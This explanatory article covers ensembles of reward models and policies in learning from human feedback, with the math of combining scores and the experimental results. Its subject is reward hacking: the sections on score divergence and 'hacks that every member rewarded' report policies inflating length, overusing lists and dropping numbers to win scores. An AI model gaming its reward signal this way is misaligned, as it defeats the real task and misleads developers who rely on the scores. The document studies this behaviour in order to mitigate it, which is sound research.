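# Ensembles of reward models and policies in learning from human feedback, and the problem of rating an ensemble

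## What is an ensemble in learning from human feedback?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that do the same job, plus a rule that combines their outputs into one. Ideally, the members make different mistakes, so the group goes wrong less often than a single model would. Learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarization. Very few people could define a good summary precisely enough for a computer to check, though most readers can tell a good one from a poor one.

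Human judgement is slow and expensive, and a system in training makes far more attempts than people could rate. Developers therefore train a second model to predict people's ratings, and let it do most of the rating. Its predictions are imperfect, and a system trained to score well on them tends to exploit the imperfections. Ensembles are one proposed remedy. Some proposals combine several of the models that do the rating, and others combine several of the systems being rated. This choice determines how much each member of the ensemble can learn from a single human judgement.

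### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The *policy* is the model that acts or writes. For any situation or question, it gives a probability to each possible action or reply. The *reward model* stands in for human judges and gives each reply to a question a single number, the score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure for language models, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions by imitating written examples (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). Next they collect human comparisons of replies and fit a reward model to them, for which OpenAI used 33,000 prompts. Then they train the policy to write replies that the reward model scores highly (OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts).

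The human part is simple. A person reads a prompt and two replies and says which reply is better. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If reply 1 has the score r₁ and reply 2 the score r₂, then

P(reply 2 beats reply 1) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives reply 1 a score of 1.0 and reply 2 a score of 2.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82 per cent chance that a person will prefer reply 2.

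Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picked reply 2, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the person picked reply 1, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes the two scores closer together, with a correction more than four times as strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict people's choices.

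Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 101 and 102.5 give the same prediction as 1.0 and 2.5. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and two reward models fitted to identical comparisons can produce scores at quite different levels. This is a practical problem when combining the models.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning: the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the sensible language model it started as. Most developers therefore add a *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure behind it), a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those it started with. The policy then maximises the average of

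score − β × (ln p − ln p₀)

where p is the probability that the policy now gives to the reply, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become twenty times as likely as it used to be costs 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one gives it more room to chase the score.

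A reward model can also be used without training the policy further. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy draws n replies to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This saves the compute that training would take, but every answer then requires n attempts. Experimenters like best-of-n because they can optimize harder against the reward model simply by raising n.

### How a good score comes apart from a good reply

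Both methods search for replies that score well, which can lead to *reward hacking*, also called overoptimisation, where replies get a high score from the reward model without being better by human standards. For example, a reward model may have learned from the comparisons it was fitted to that long, confident replies usually win. A policy trained against it can then learn to write long, confident replies, which raises its scores without making its answers more helpful. Lambert names this as a typical case, along with odder ones in which a policy repeats rare words that happen to raise the score.

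The policy does get better at what it was trained to do, on new prompts as well as old, but the score it was trained to raise is the wrong target. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The score becomes a worse target as training continues, because the policy drifts towards replies unlike any that people compared. A survey of the field by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that many existing reward models still struggle with inputs unlike those they were trained on. A KL penalty slows the drift but does not correct the score.

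Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who worked on Anthropic's early assistants in 2022. They split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. Both models' scores rose for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the score from the model used for training kept rising, but the gains no longer carried over to the other model.

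So some of the errors the policy had learned to exploit were specific to one reward model, and a second model, fitted to different comparisons of the same kind, did not share them. This is the main argument for using an ensemble. It also suggests a limit, since a mistake common to both halves of the data would have raised both scores and gone unnoticed.

### What does the rating now

Reward models are no longer the only stand-ins for a true measure of quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides these stand-ins into trained reward models, rule-based rewards and language models that act as judges. A rule-based reward is an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. It works badly where many different answers are acceptable, as with a proof. A judge reads a reply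 and grades it according to written instructions.

Developers combine rules, reward models and judges because each fails in a different way. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model of that name, describes the trade-offs. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a plain score give steady signals and make training efficient, but they are the most open to reward hacking. Judges resist hacking better, but their verdicts vary more from one occasion to the next. GLM-5's developers use all three together.

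Trained reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe systems that use one to choose among candidate answers to a user's question, and others that use one to filter machine-written text for training the next model.

Human comparisons are still part of these methods, though they have become scarce. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA trained a large language model with HelpSteer3, a framework built on human preference data, and used it as the reward model to compare every pair of replies to a prompt. Lambert puts the price of a single human comparison at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a verdict from an AI judge. Anyone designing an ensemble therefore has to consider how much it will need to spend on human comparisons.

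### Three things that people call an ensemble

The oldest kind in this field is an *ensemble of reward models*, in which several reward models score the same reply and a rule combines their scores into one. It dates from the start of the modern method in 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. The paper used comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

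Their reward function was an average over several predictors. Each predictor learned from its own random sample of the human comparisons, drawn with replacement, so that some comparisons appeared twice or more in a given sample and others not at all. Because the level and spread of the scores were arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues first rescaled each predictor's output separately and only then averaged. (They also used disagreement among the predictors to choose which clips to show people next.)

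Reward hacking could still occur despite the averaging. In one variant, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent that played Pong, a simple form of table tennis, then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. That variant apparently changed only the timing of the questions, so the averaging was still in place. Six years later, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used ensembles differently, testing rules for combining the members' scores that treat disagreement as a warning and lower the result.

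The members of such an ensemble learn from human feedback separately, before their outputs are combined. People compare pairs of replies, and their judgements are only about the replies, so every member can learn from every comparison. Suppose a person prefers reply 2 to reply 1. One member had scored reply 2 higher by 0.9, which gave the person's choice a probability of 0.71. Another had scored it lower by 0.5, which gave the choice a probability of 0.38. The formula gives a penalty of 0.34 for the first member and 0.97 for the second, so the member that was wrong gets the larger correction. Because each member has its own penalty, nobody has to work out which one caused an error. A larger ensemble also doesn't need more human work, since five members can learn from the same comparisons as one, and a member added a year later can learn from the old comparisons.

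People also use "ensemble" for averaging the *weights* of several models, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, to produce a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. According to Lambert, Cohere's developers did something similar with Command A by merging models they had trained for separate specialities. A related technique trains one student model to imitate several specialist teachers, as NVIDIA's developers did for the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In both cases, human feedback can shape the separate models beforehand, but any later rating applies only to the resulting single model.

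In an *ensemble of policies*, several policies face the same situation and each proposes an action or a reply. A rule such as a majority vote then turns these proposals into one *combined action*, the only output visible outside the ensemble. If people rate what they see, their feedback applies to the combined action rather than to each member's proposal.

Suppose three policies steer a delivery robot. At a junction, two vote to turn left and one votes to turn right. The robot turns left, and a person watching rates the move as bad. It seems natural to correct the two policies that voted left, but it is much less clear what the third should learn. Its vote against a bad move seems to count in its favour, yet the rating doesn't show whether turning right would have been any better. If all three policies train on the same rating, the third receives a penalty for a move it voted against.

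*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which part of a system is responsible for a good or bad result. An ensemble of reward models avoids this problem because people can check each member's prediction directly against the human answer. An ensemble of policies can avoid it too, if people judge each member's proposal separately or a reward model scores the proposals one by one. The first option takes more human time. The second depends on the reward model being accurate about actions that people may never have watched, such as the right turn that the robot did not take.

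## How are the scores of several reward models combined into one?

The simplest rule is to average the scores, so that one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Averaging improves accuracy less when the models make similar mistakes.

### How much averaging removes

Suppose M reward models score the same reply. Each score misses the reply's true quality by some error, and over many replies a member's errors average out to zero. Write s² for the variance of one member's errors (the average of their squares) and r for the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the mean score then has the variance

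s² × (r + (1 − r) / M)

The formula comes from expanding the square of the mean error. Of the resulting products, M are a member's error multiplied by itself, and these average s². The other M × (M − 1) are the errors of two different members multiplied together, and these average r × s². Adding up the averages of all the products and dividing by M² gives the formula.

With five members and r = 0, the variance drops to 0.20 s². With r = 0.6, it drops only to 0.68 s², and even a thousand members would not bring it below 0.60 s². If every member makes the same error on a reply, the mean has that error too, however large the ensemble is. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves this for teams of language models that estimate quantities, where the correlation between errors was 0.70 to 0.95.

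The formula also gives the number of fully independent members that would do as well, which is M / (1 + (M − 1) × r). Five members at r = 0.6 are therefore worth about one and a half independent ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated this number for a panel of four learned judges and also got about 1.5. Their estimate is rough because they measured the judges' errors against another learned judge rather than people. This method counts noise in the outside judge as an error shared by all four, and it misses errors that the outside judge shares with them.

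Choosing more varied models may help less than hoped. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 language models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, thirty estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families. These were not reward models, but reward models start out as language models and could easily inherit the same correlated errors.

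Variance alone doesn't show what happens when a system goes looking for high scores. In best-of-n sampling, a reply can win by being good or by being overrated. Afrin and Shihab therefore bounded the damage after selection. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2 × v × ln n)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error (and leaving aside any constant added to every reply's score). Take s = 1 and n = 16. The bound is 2.35 for a single reward model, 1.94 for five members with r = 0.6, and 1.05 for five unrelated members. Raising n to 256 makes each of these about 41 per cent larger. Averaging weakens the pull of overrated replies, but a determined search can win back much of what it gained.

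### A proof, and what it takes for granted

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that supports averaging. It compares a policy trained on the mean of M reward models with one trained on the true reward, under the same KL penalty. The upper bound on the gap in true reward between the two policies is proportional to 1/√M, so using four times as many reward models halves the bound. The theorem assumes that scores stay within some range, that the reward models are independent draws from some training process, and that for every reply the average score over that process equals the true reward.

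The proof starts from the known result that the policy with the best trade-off between score and KL penalty gives each reply its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the score are therefore exponentiated. If β is 0.1, overrating a reply by 0.5 multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 150.

From this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the true reward lost by training on a faulty score is at most a constant times the typical size of the score's errors, measured on replies from the starting model. By the variance formula with r set to zero, the squared error of the mean of M members is one M-th of a single member's, so the typical size of the mean's errors falls as 1/√M.

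If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the expression in the proof allows the constant to reach nearly five billion. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement but no usable estimate of how many members a developer needs.

A more serious worry is the condition that members are right on average. When the squared error is multiplied out, the proof needs every product of two different members' errors to average zero. Independence allows the average of each product to be replaced by the product of two averages. It is the second condition that makes those averages zero. Without it, each product contributes b², where b is the error that the training process produces on average, and the mean squared error becomes

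b² + (variance of one member's own errors) / M

If every member overrates long replies by 0.5 and also makes independent errors with a variance of 1, the average of five members has a mean squared error of 0.45 on those replies, and the average of a hundred has 0.26. Adding more members can't reduce the error below 0.25. The policy still converges as the ensemble grows, but to one that gives long replies about 150 times too much weight when β is 0.1.

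The members of an ordinary ensemble are not both independent and right on average. Developers commonly train them all on the same comparisons and vary only the random seed. Given that data set, the training runs are independent, but their average depends on the data and the architecture, including any preference the raters have for confident answers. Suppose instead that fresh comparisons are drawn each time the whole ensemble is trained. Being right on average is then more plausible, at least if people's judgements have no common bias, but the members are no longer independent, because they share whichever comparisons were drawn. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list the assumption that members are right on average among their limitations and leave systematic bias to later work. Their result explains why ensembles remove errors that come from chance in training, which is useful, but it doesn't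 cover errors that come from the data.

They also show how far off a member's scores can be even when it fits its training data perfectly. If people compared helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, the data would not determine the gap in score between the two groups. A reward model could add 10 to the score of every helpful answer and subtract 10 from the score of every refusal without changing its predictions for those comparisons.

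### Giving the members a common zero

Every reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula has a milder version of this freedom. The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so training can add any constant to all of a prompt's scores, and a different constant for each prompt, without affecting the fit.

Taking the mean keeps the ranking of replies to a prompt unchanged, because each member's constant shifts the mean of every reply by the same amount. With the minimum, the constants can decide which reply wins. Suppose two members score reply A above reply B by 0.5, and a third scores B above A by 0.2. If the third member's scores are near 0 and the others' are near 10, the minimum is always the third member's score, and B wins. If the first member's scores were far below the others', A would win. The median has the same defect, since it follows whichever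 member's scores are in the middle. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore call the median and the minimum meaningless when each member can have a different constant.

The arbitrary constants in the members' scores also distort measures of disagreement. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of ways to quantify uncertainty in reward models, people who build ensembles often overlook these constants, which then inflate the standard deviation across members. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) makes the more general point that every non-linear transformation of a score is sensitive to the constant.

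Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training. Their reward models maximise the average of

ln σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply) − η × (score of preferred reply + score of rejected reply)²

where η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but a penalty in something that training maximises needs a minus.) The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The second costs nothing when the two scores lie at equal distances above and below zero. A pair scored 101 and 102.5 has a sum of 203.5, and with η at 0.01 the penalty is about 414, against a penalty of 0.20 for the fit. Sliding both scores down to −0.75 and 0.75 removes the whole 414 and leaves the difference at 1.5. Zero then means roughly "as good as the replies people compared for this prompt", and it means so for every member.

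TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, offers this penalty as an option, and the *TRL documentation* gives 0.01 as an example weight. The penalty is off by default, so anyone who trains five reward models with the standard settings and takes the minimum of their scores may well run into the problem.

The scores can also be corrected after training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* picks a reference reply for each prompt and subtracts its score from all the others. *DARC* (2026) standardises the scores instead. For each prompt and each member, it subtracts the average score over all candidate replies and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. This also puts members with wide and narrow ranges on one scale. Standardising requires all the candidates before any can be scored, which is not a problem for best-of-n. However,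 if a member scores all the candidates almost the same, standardising stretches its small differences until they count as much as any other member's. Rescaling a member's scores once over a whole data set isn't enough because, as Afrin and Shihab note, the constants vary from prompt to prompt.

Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a reply is toxic, don't have this freedom, so their scores can be combined by minimum or median without adjustment. For the helpful answers and refusals that nobody compared with each other, the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues solves only part of the problem. It would pull the average score of both groups towards zero, so the ensemble members would agree, but their scores would no longer reflect any real difference in quality between the groups.

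### The rules on one example

Once the members' scores share a common zero, the rules differ in how they treat disagreement. Suppose five members score one reply 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −1.0, and all five score a rival reply 1.0. Every rule in the table gives the rival a combined score of 1.0, because its five scores are identical.

| Rule | Score of the first reply | Reply ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
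| Mean | 1.38 | first |
| Median | 1.90 | first |
| Minimum | −1.00 | rival |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.18 | rival |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.66 | rival |

(The variance here is 1.43, from dividing the sum of squared deviations by five, and the standard deviation is 1.20.)

The right choice depends on why the fifth member's score is low. It may have detected that the reply is fluent but made up, or it may just be bad at judging replies with an unusual layout. We can't tell which from the five scores alone. Choosing a *conservative* rule, which lowers the combined score when members disagree, means betting that the low score reflects a real flaw.

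*The mean* is not conservative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out that one member that overestimates a reply raises its mean score, even if the other members score it correctly. With five members, an overestimate of 5 points by one of them adds 1 point to the mean, which is often enough to give that reply the highest score.

*The median* ignores that member. If four members score a reply 0 and the fifth scores it 10, the median is 0 and the exploit fails. But the median also ignores a single low score, which may be a warning. In the example, the median would still be 1.90 if the fifth member had given −100. It suits developers who worry about one extreme score in either direction, but it fails once a policy has found an exploit that works on three of the five members.

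*The minimum* has no settings to tune and is safe against overestimates as long as at least one member doesn't make them. But one mistaken low score is enough to give a good reply a low combined score, and every added member is another chance of such a mistake. Even without any exploit, the lowest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.54. This drop matters because it is larger for replies on which members' scores are noisy, and these tend to be the unusual replies, good or bad.

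*The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation* lies between these extremes. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract one standard deviation. *RewardUQ* lets the user choose the multiple and treats the result as the bottom of a range of plausible scores. The top of the range is the mean plus the same amount.

*The mean minus a multiple of the variance* is similar to the version with the standard deviation, but it is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If every member's scores double, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the standard deviation version ranks the replies as before. The variance quadruples, so the same multiple gives a penalty twice as large relative to the mean. Using the variance also increases the penalty for one distant outlier relative to several small disagreements. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses this version and found that a multiple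 of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n. In the example, the preferred reply changes at a multiple of about 0.27.

Another rule is to weight the members unequally, giving more weight to those whose errors are small and less correlated with the others'. For example, suppose three members each have error variance s². Two are near-copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the third's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. Equal weights give the combined score an error variance of 0.53 s². The best weights, about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, reduce it to 0.49 s². The gain is small, and finding the weights requires estimating the errors, which requires some measure of true quality.

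Another approach is to transform the scores before averaging them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* subtracts the reference reply's score from each score and applies ln σ to the difference. Going from 2 points below the reference to 1 point below then adds 0.81 to the transformed score, while going from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.08. Because further gains above the reference add so little, they can't easily make up for one very low score. With the rival as the reference, the first reply in the example averages −0.683 and the rival −0.693, so the two are nearly tied.

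In experiments, the choice of rule has mattered less than one might expect from the table. Afrin and Shihab, for instance, found no rule that reliably picked better replies than the plain mean.

### One formula behind three of the rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty have different origins, and papers mostly present them as rules of thumb. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived a single expression that contains all three.

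The derivation imagines an opponent who wants the reply to look bad. The members start with equal weights of 1/M, and the opponent may shift weight towards those with low scores. Shifting has a cost, b times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones, the same measure of distance that the KL penalty uses for policies. The reply's effective score is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

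Σ qᵢ × scoreᵢ + b × Σ qᵢ × ln(M × qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the new weight of member i and the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero shows that the best choice for the opponent makes qᵢ proportional to e^(−scoreᵢ/b). Let C be the average of e^(−score/b) over the members. Then M × qᵢ equals e^(−scoreᵢ/b) / C, and its logarithm is −scoreᵢ/b − ln C. Put that into the second sum and the part with the scores becomes −Σ qᵢ × scoreᵢ, which cancels the first sum exactly. What is left is

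effective score = −b × ln E[e^(−score/b)]

with E standing for the plain average over members.

In the example with b = 1, the opponent puts 83 per cent of the weight on the member that scored −1.0. This lowers the weighted average to −0.495. Adding the penalty of 0.916 for shifting the weights gives an effective score of 0.42. The rival's score stays at 1.0, so the rival wins.

A large b penalizes shifting the weights so heavily that they stay nearly equal, and the effective score approaches the mean. At b = 10, the first reply gets 1.30. A small b barely penalizes shifting, so nearly all the weight moves to the lowest score and the effective score approaches the minimum. At b = 0.1, the first reply gets −0.84. The two replies tie at a b of about 2.3. The more wrong a developer thinks the ensemble might be, the smaller the b they would choose.

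The variance rule appears when the scores follow a Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Expanding the logarithm gives

mean − variance / (2b) + further terms

and for a Gaussian all the further terms are zero. Subtracting half the variance is therefore the same as setting b to 1 and treating the members as a sample from a bell curve. The five scores in the example are nothing like one, with four bunched together and one far below, and the approximation gives 0.66 where the full formula gives 0.42. With a small b the approximation fails badly in the other direction. At b = 0.1 it subtracts five times the variance and scores the first reply −5.8, though no member went lower than −1.0. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw themselves: no reweighting of the members could produce such a score.

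For simplicity, they propose setting b equal to β, the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers wouldn't have to tune a separate number. They concede that b and β serve different purposes. The proposal looks doubtful at the penalties people use. Some runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a β of 0.01. Setting b to that value would mean subtracting 50 times the variance, which is 100 times the multiple that worked best for best-of-n in that paper.

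Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart to the pessimistic formula, b × ln E[e^(score/b)], by treating the uncertain score in the standard Bayesian way, with no opponent. Uncertainty then *raises* the effective score, because a reply that might be excellent is worth a try. The first reply in the example would get 1.78 at b = 1. Both versions can be derived mathematically, so the reason to prefer the pessimistic one is experience with reward hacking. Among the replies that a policy finds by optimizing for high scores, the ones that members disagree about are more likely to be overrated than excellent.

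A variance estimated from only a few members is imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is √(2/(M − 1)), which is about 71 per cent with five members and 47 per cent with ten. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 200 members. Hahami and colleagues divide by M − 1 instead of M, which makes the variance in the example 1.79, give or take 1.27. Subtracting half of it gives the first reply a score between −0.15 and 1.12. The rival's 1.0 lies inside that range, so chance in the training of five models could decide which reply wins. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the further terms in the expansion are even harder to estimate and the full formula reacts strongly to a single low score when b is small.

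### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

More members would cure the estimation problem. They would not cure a blind spot that all conservative rules have, which is that they respond only to errors on which members differ. Under the same assumptions as the variance formula, and with a common zero, the average variance of the scores across members is

s² × (1 − r) × (M − 1) / M

For five members, this is 0.80 s² when their errors are uncorrelated and 0.32 s² when r is 0.6. The error variance of the mean rises from 0.20 s² to 0.68 s² over the same range. The penalty for disagreement therefore shrinks as the members' errors become more correlated, even though the mean becomes less reliable.

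Afrin and Shihab prove that no rule computed from the scores can solve this problem. Any given set of scores could arise because long replies are as good as the members rate them, or because long replies are one point worse and every member overrates them by one point. Since the scores are identical in both cases, so are the disagreements between members and the result of any rule computed from the scores. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an automatic check of the answer.

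That evidence has to be accurate, because a noisy outside measure adds its own mistakes to every comparison with a member, which makes it look as though all members share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. They then tried to turn this result into a guarantee for an ensemble that scores answers to school mathematics problems, using exact answer-checking as one of the measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance they wanted to estimate was around 0.02. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. A computer can easily check that many mathematics answers, but people would have to judge summaries or advice.

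## How far do ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking?

Ensembles of reward models usually delay reward hacking or reduce the damage it does, but seldom prevent it. One early paper, from 2023, found that conservative ensembles nearly eliminated the problem, but another from the same year found hacks that every member of an ensemble rewarded. Most later evidence supports the second paper.

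### The first test, with a model in place of people

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a better measure of quality than the reward model they are testing. Asking people to judge replies throughout training would be very expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues therefore used a *gold reward model*, a larger reward model that stands in for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced this method shortly before.

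A policy with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) generated two replies to each of 46,000 prompts, and the researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label the better reply. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of these labels at random, because human raters disagree about that often. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. The five formed a *finetune ensemble*, meaning they shared one pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for later training. The seed set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

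In the best-of-n experiments, the policy generated up to 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. With clean labels, choosing replies by the ensemble's score gave a final gold score about 30 per cent above the average for a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain reached about 75 per cent. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so the direction of the gains is more informative than their size. The gold score did not fall as n grew when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell under the plain mean with flipped labels.

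Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, which greatly lowered the policy's final gold score.

The ensemble still helped when its members were about as large as the policy and when the amount of training data varied, so it did more than compensate for weak reward models.

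The design does favour ensembles in one respect, because random label flips don't give the members a shared bias, such as a preference for long replies or lists. A systematic bias in the labels could come only from the gold model, whose ratings are treated as the truth. If the gold model overrates long replies, a policy that learns to write them is counted as an improvement.

### The same question with human judgements

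Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. Five reward models from the same pretraining run form a *finetune ensemble*, and five from different runs form a *pretrain ensemble*, which takes much more compute to build.

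The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and summarizing documents without contradicting them. The reward models for the last task were trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost interchangeable. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, correctly predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed more on replies that best-of-n had selected for high scores. Given the same 16 summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different one as best more than half the time.

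Each reward model naturally gave the responses it ranked highest better scores than the other models did. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated those responses compared with models from other runs, evidently because they shared some errors from pretraining. This difference between same-run and other-run models was no smaller in larger models.

The best-of-n results fit this pattern. A still larger T5 reward model compared the selected summaries with ones from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3 per cent of the comparisons, those chosen by the mean of a finetune ensemble won 87.3 per cent, and those chosen by the mean of a pretrain ensemble won 90 per cent. The finetune ensemble thus lost about a seventh fewer comparisons than the single model, and the pretrain ensemble about a third fewer.

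Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from where they started. In many runs, the larger T5 model's score fell while the training objective was still improving. This was most common with single reward models and still frequent with finetune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to choose between replies. Its choices confirmed that ensembles did better than single reward models, but also revealed more reward hacking than the T5 scores had. An ensemble can look safer than it is when the judge was trained on the same data as the reward models.

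### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also counted features in the trained policies' outputs that had become far more common than in the human data. In the assistant task, about 8 per cent of the replies in the data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other replies. After training, about half of the policy's replies were lists, both with three of the five members when each was used alone and with the pretrain ensemble that averaged all five.

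The policy's summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original text. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy took that preference to an extreme. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that avoided errors in numbers by leaving numbers out. All the ensemble members rewarded this strategy, and ensembles brought little improvement on that task.

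Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work showing that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. There, each member extends the trends it has learned, and members that learned from the same data extend them in similar ways, so they can agree even about replies very unlike the ones they learned from.

A penalty for disagreement may not help when the members share an error. Suppose five members have each learned to add about 1 point for every 50 extra characters in a summary, and the amount they add has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across members. For a summary that is d steps of 50 characters longer than usual, the mean bonus is d and the standard deviation is 0.1 × d. Disagreement grows with length, but the bonus grows ten times as fast. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves a bonus of 0.9 ×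 d, so the policy can always gain by writing more.

Taking the minimum fails in the same way as long as every member's score rises with length. Subtracting half the variance gives d − 0.005 × d², which peaks only at d = 100, when the summary is 5,000 characters too long.

### Why the two papers disagree

The labels probably explain part of the difference. Human judgements reflect real preferences, such as a preference for longer summaries, that every ensemble member learns and a policy can exaggerate, whereas randomly flipping labels adds no such preference.

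The choice of ensemble doesn't explain why Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results than Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, which Eisenstein and colleagues found did worse than pretrain ensembles, so on that basis their results should have been less encouraging. The amount of search in best-of-n doesn't explain the difference either, because Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 replies and Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64.

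Coste and colleagues followed a policy through one training run and recorded its gold score as it moved away from the starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving. They point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest-scoring replies available at that distance from the starting model. Such a policy has also had less time to find exploits.

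The papers differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't settle how much each difference matters. But the experiment that used real human comparisons is the better guide for anyone planning to train on such data.

### Do separately built models make different mistakes?

If varying the pretraining seed helps, combining reward models from different developers ought to help more, since their data and architectures also differ. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of replies, one sound and one deliberately flawed.

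When the flaw involved false or unsupported authority, two of the eight models usually preferred the flawed reply. The other six chose the sound one 84 to 98 per cent of the time, so a mixed ensemble would probably catch most such cases. Failures were more widespread when the flawed reply lacked necessary caveats. Two models usually preferred that reply, and even the best of the eight failed on 23 per cent of the pairs. Exactly how well an ensemble would do depends on whether the models failed on the same pairs, which we can't determine from these rates.

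Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit directly by testing every subset of five learned judges, using best-of-32 on school mathematics problems. Compared with the average single judge, all five together clearly reduced how far the winning answer's score overstated its quality. The share of correct picks rose by only about 3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 5.8.

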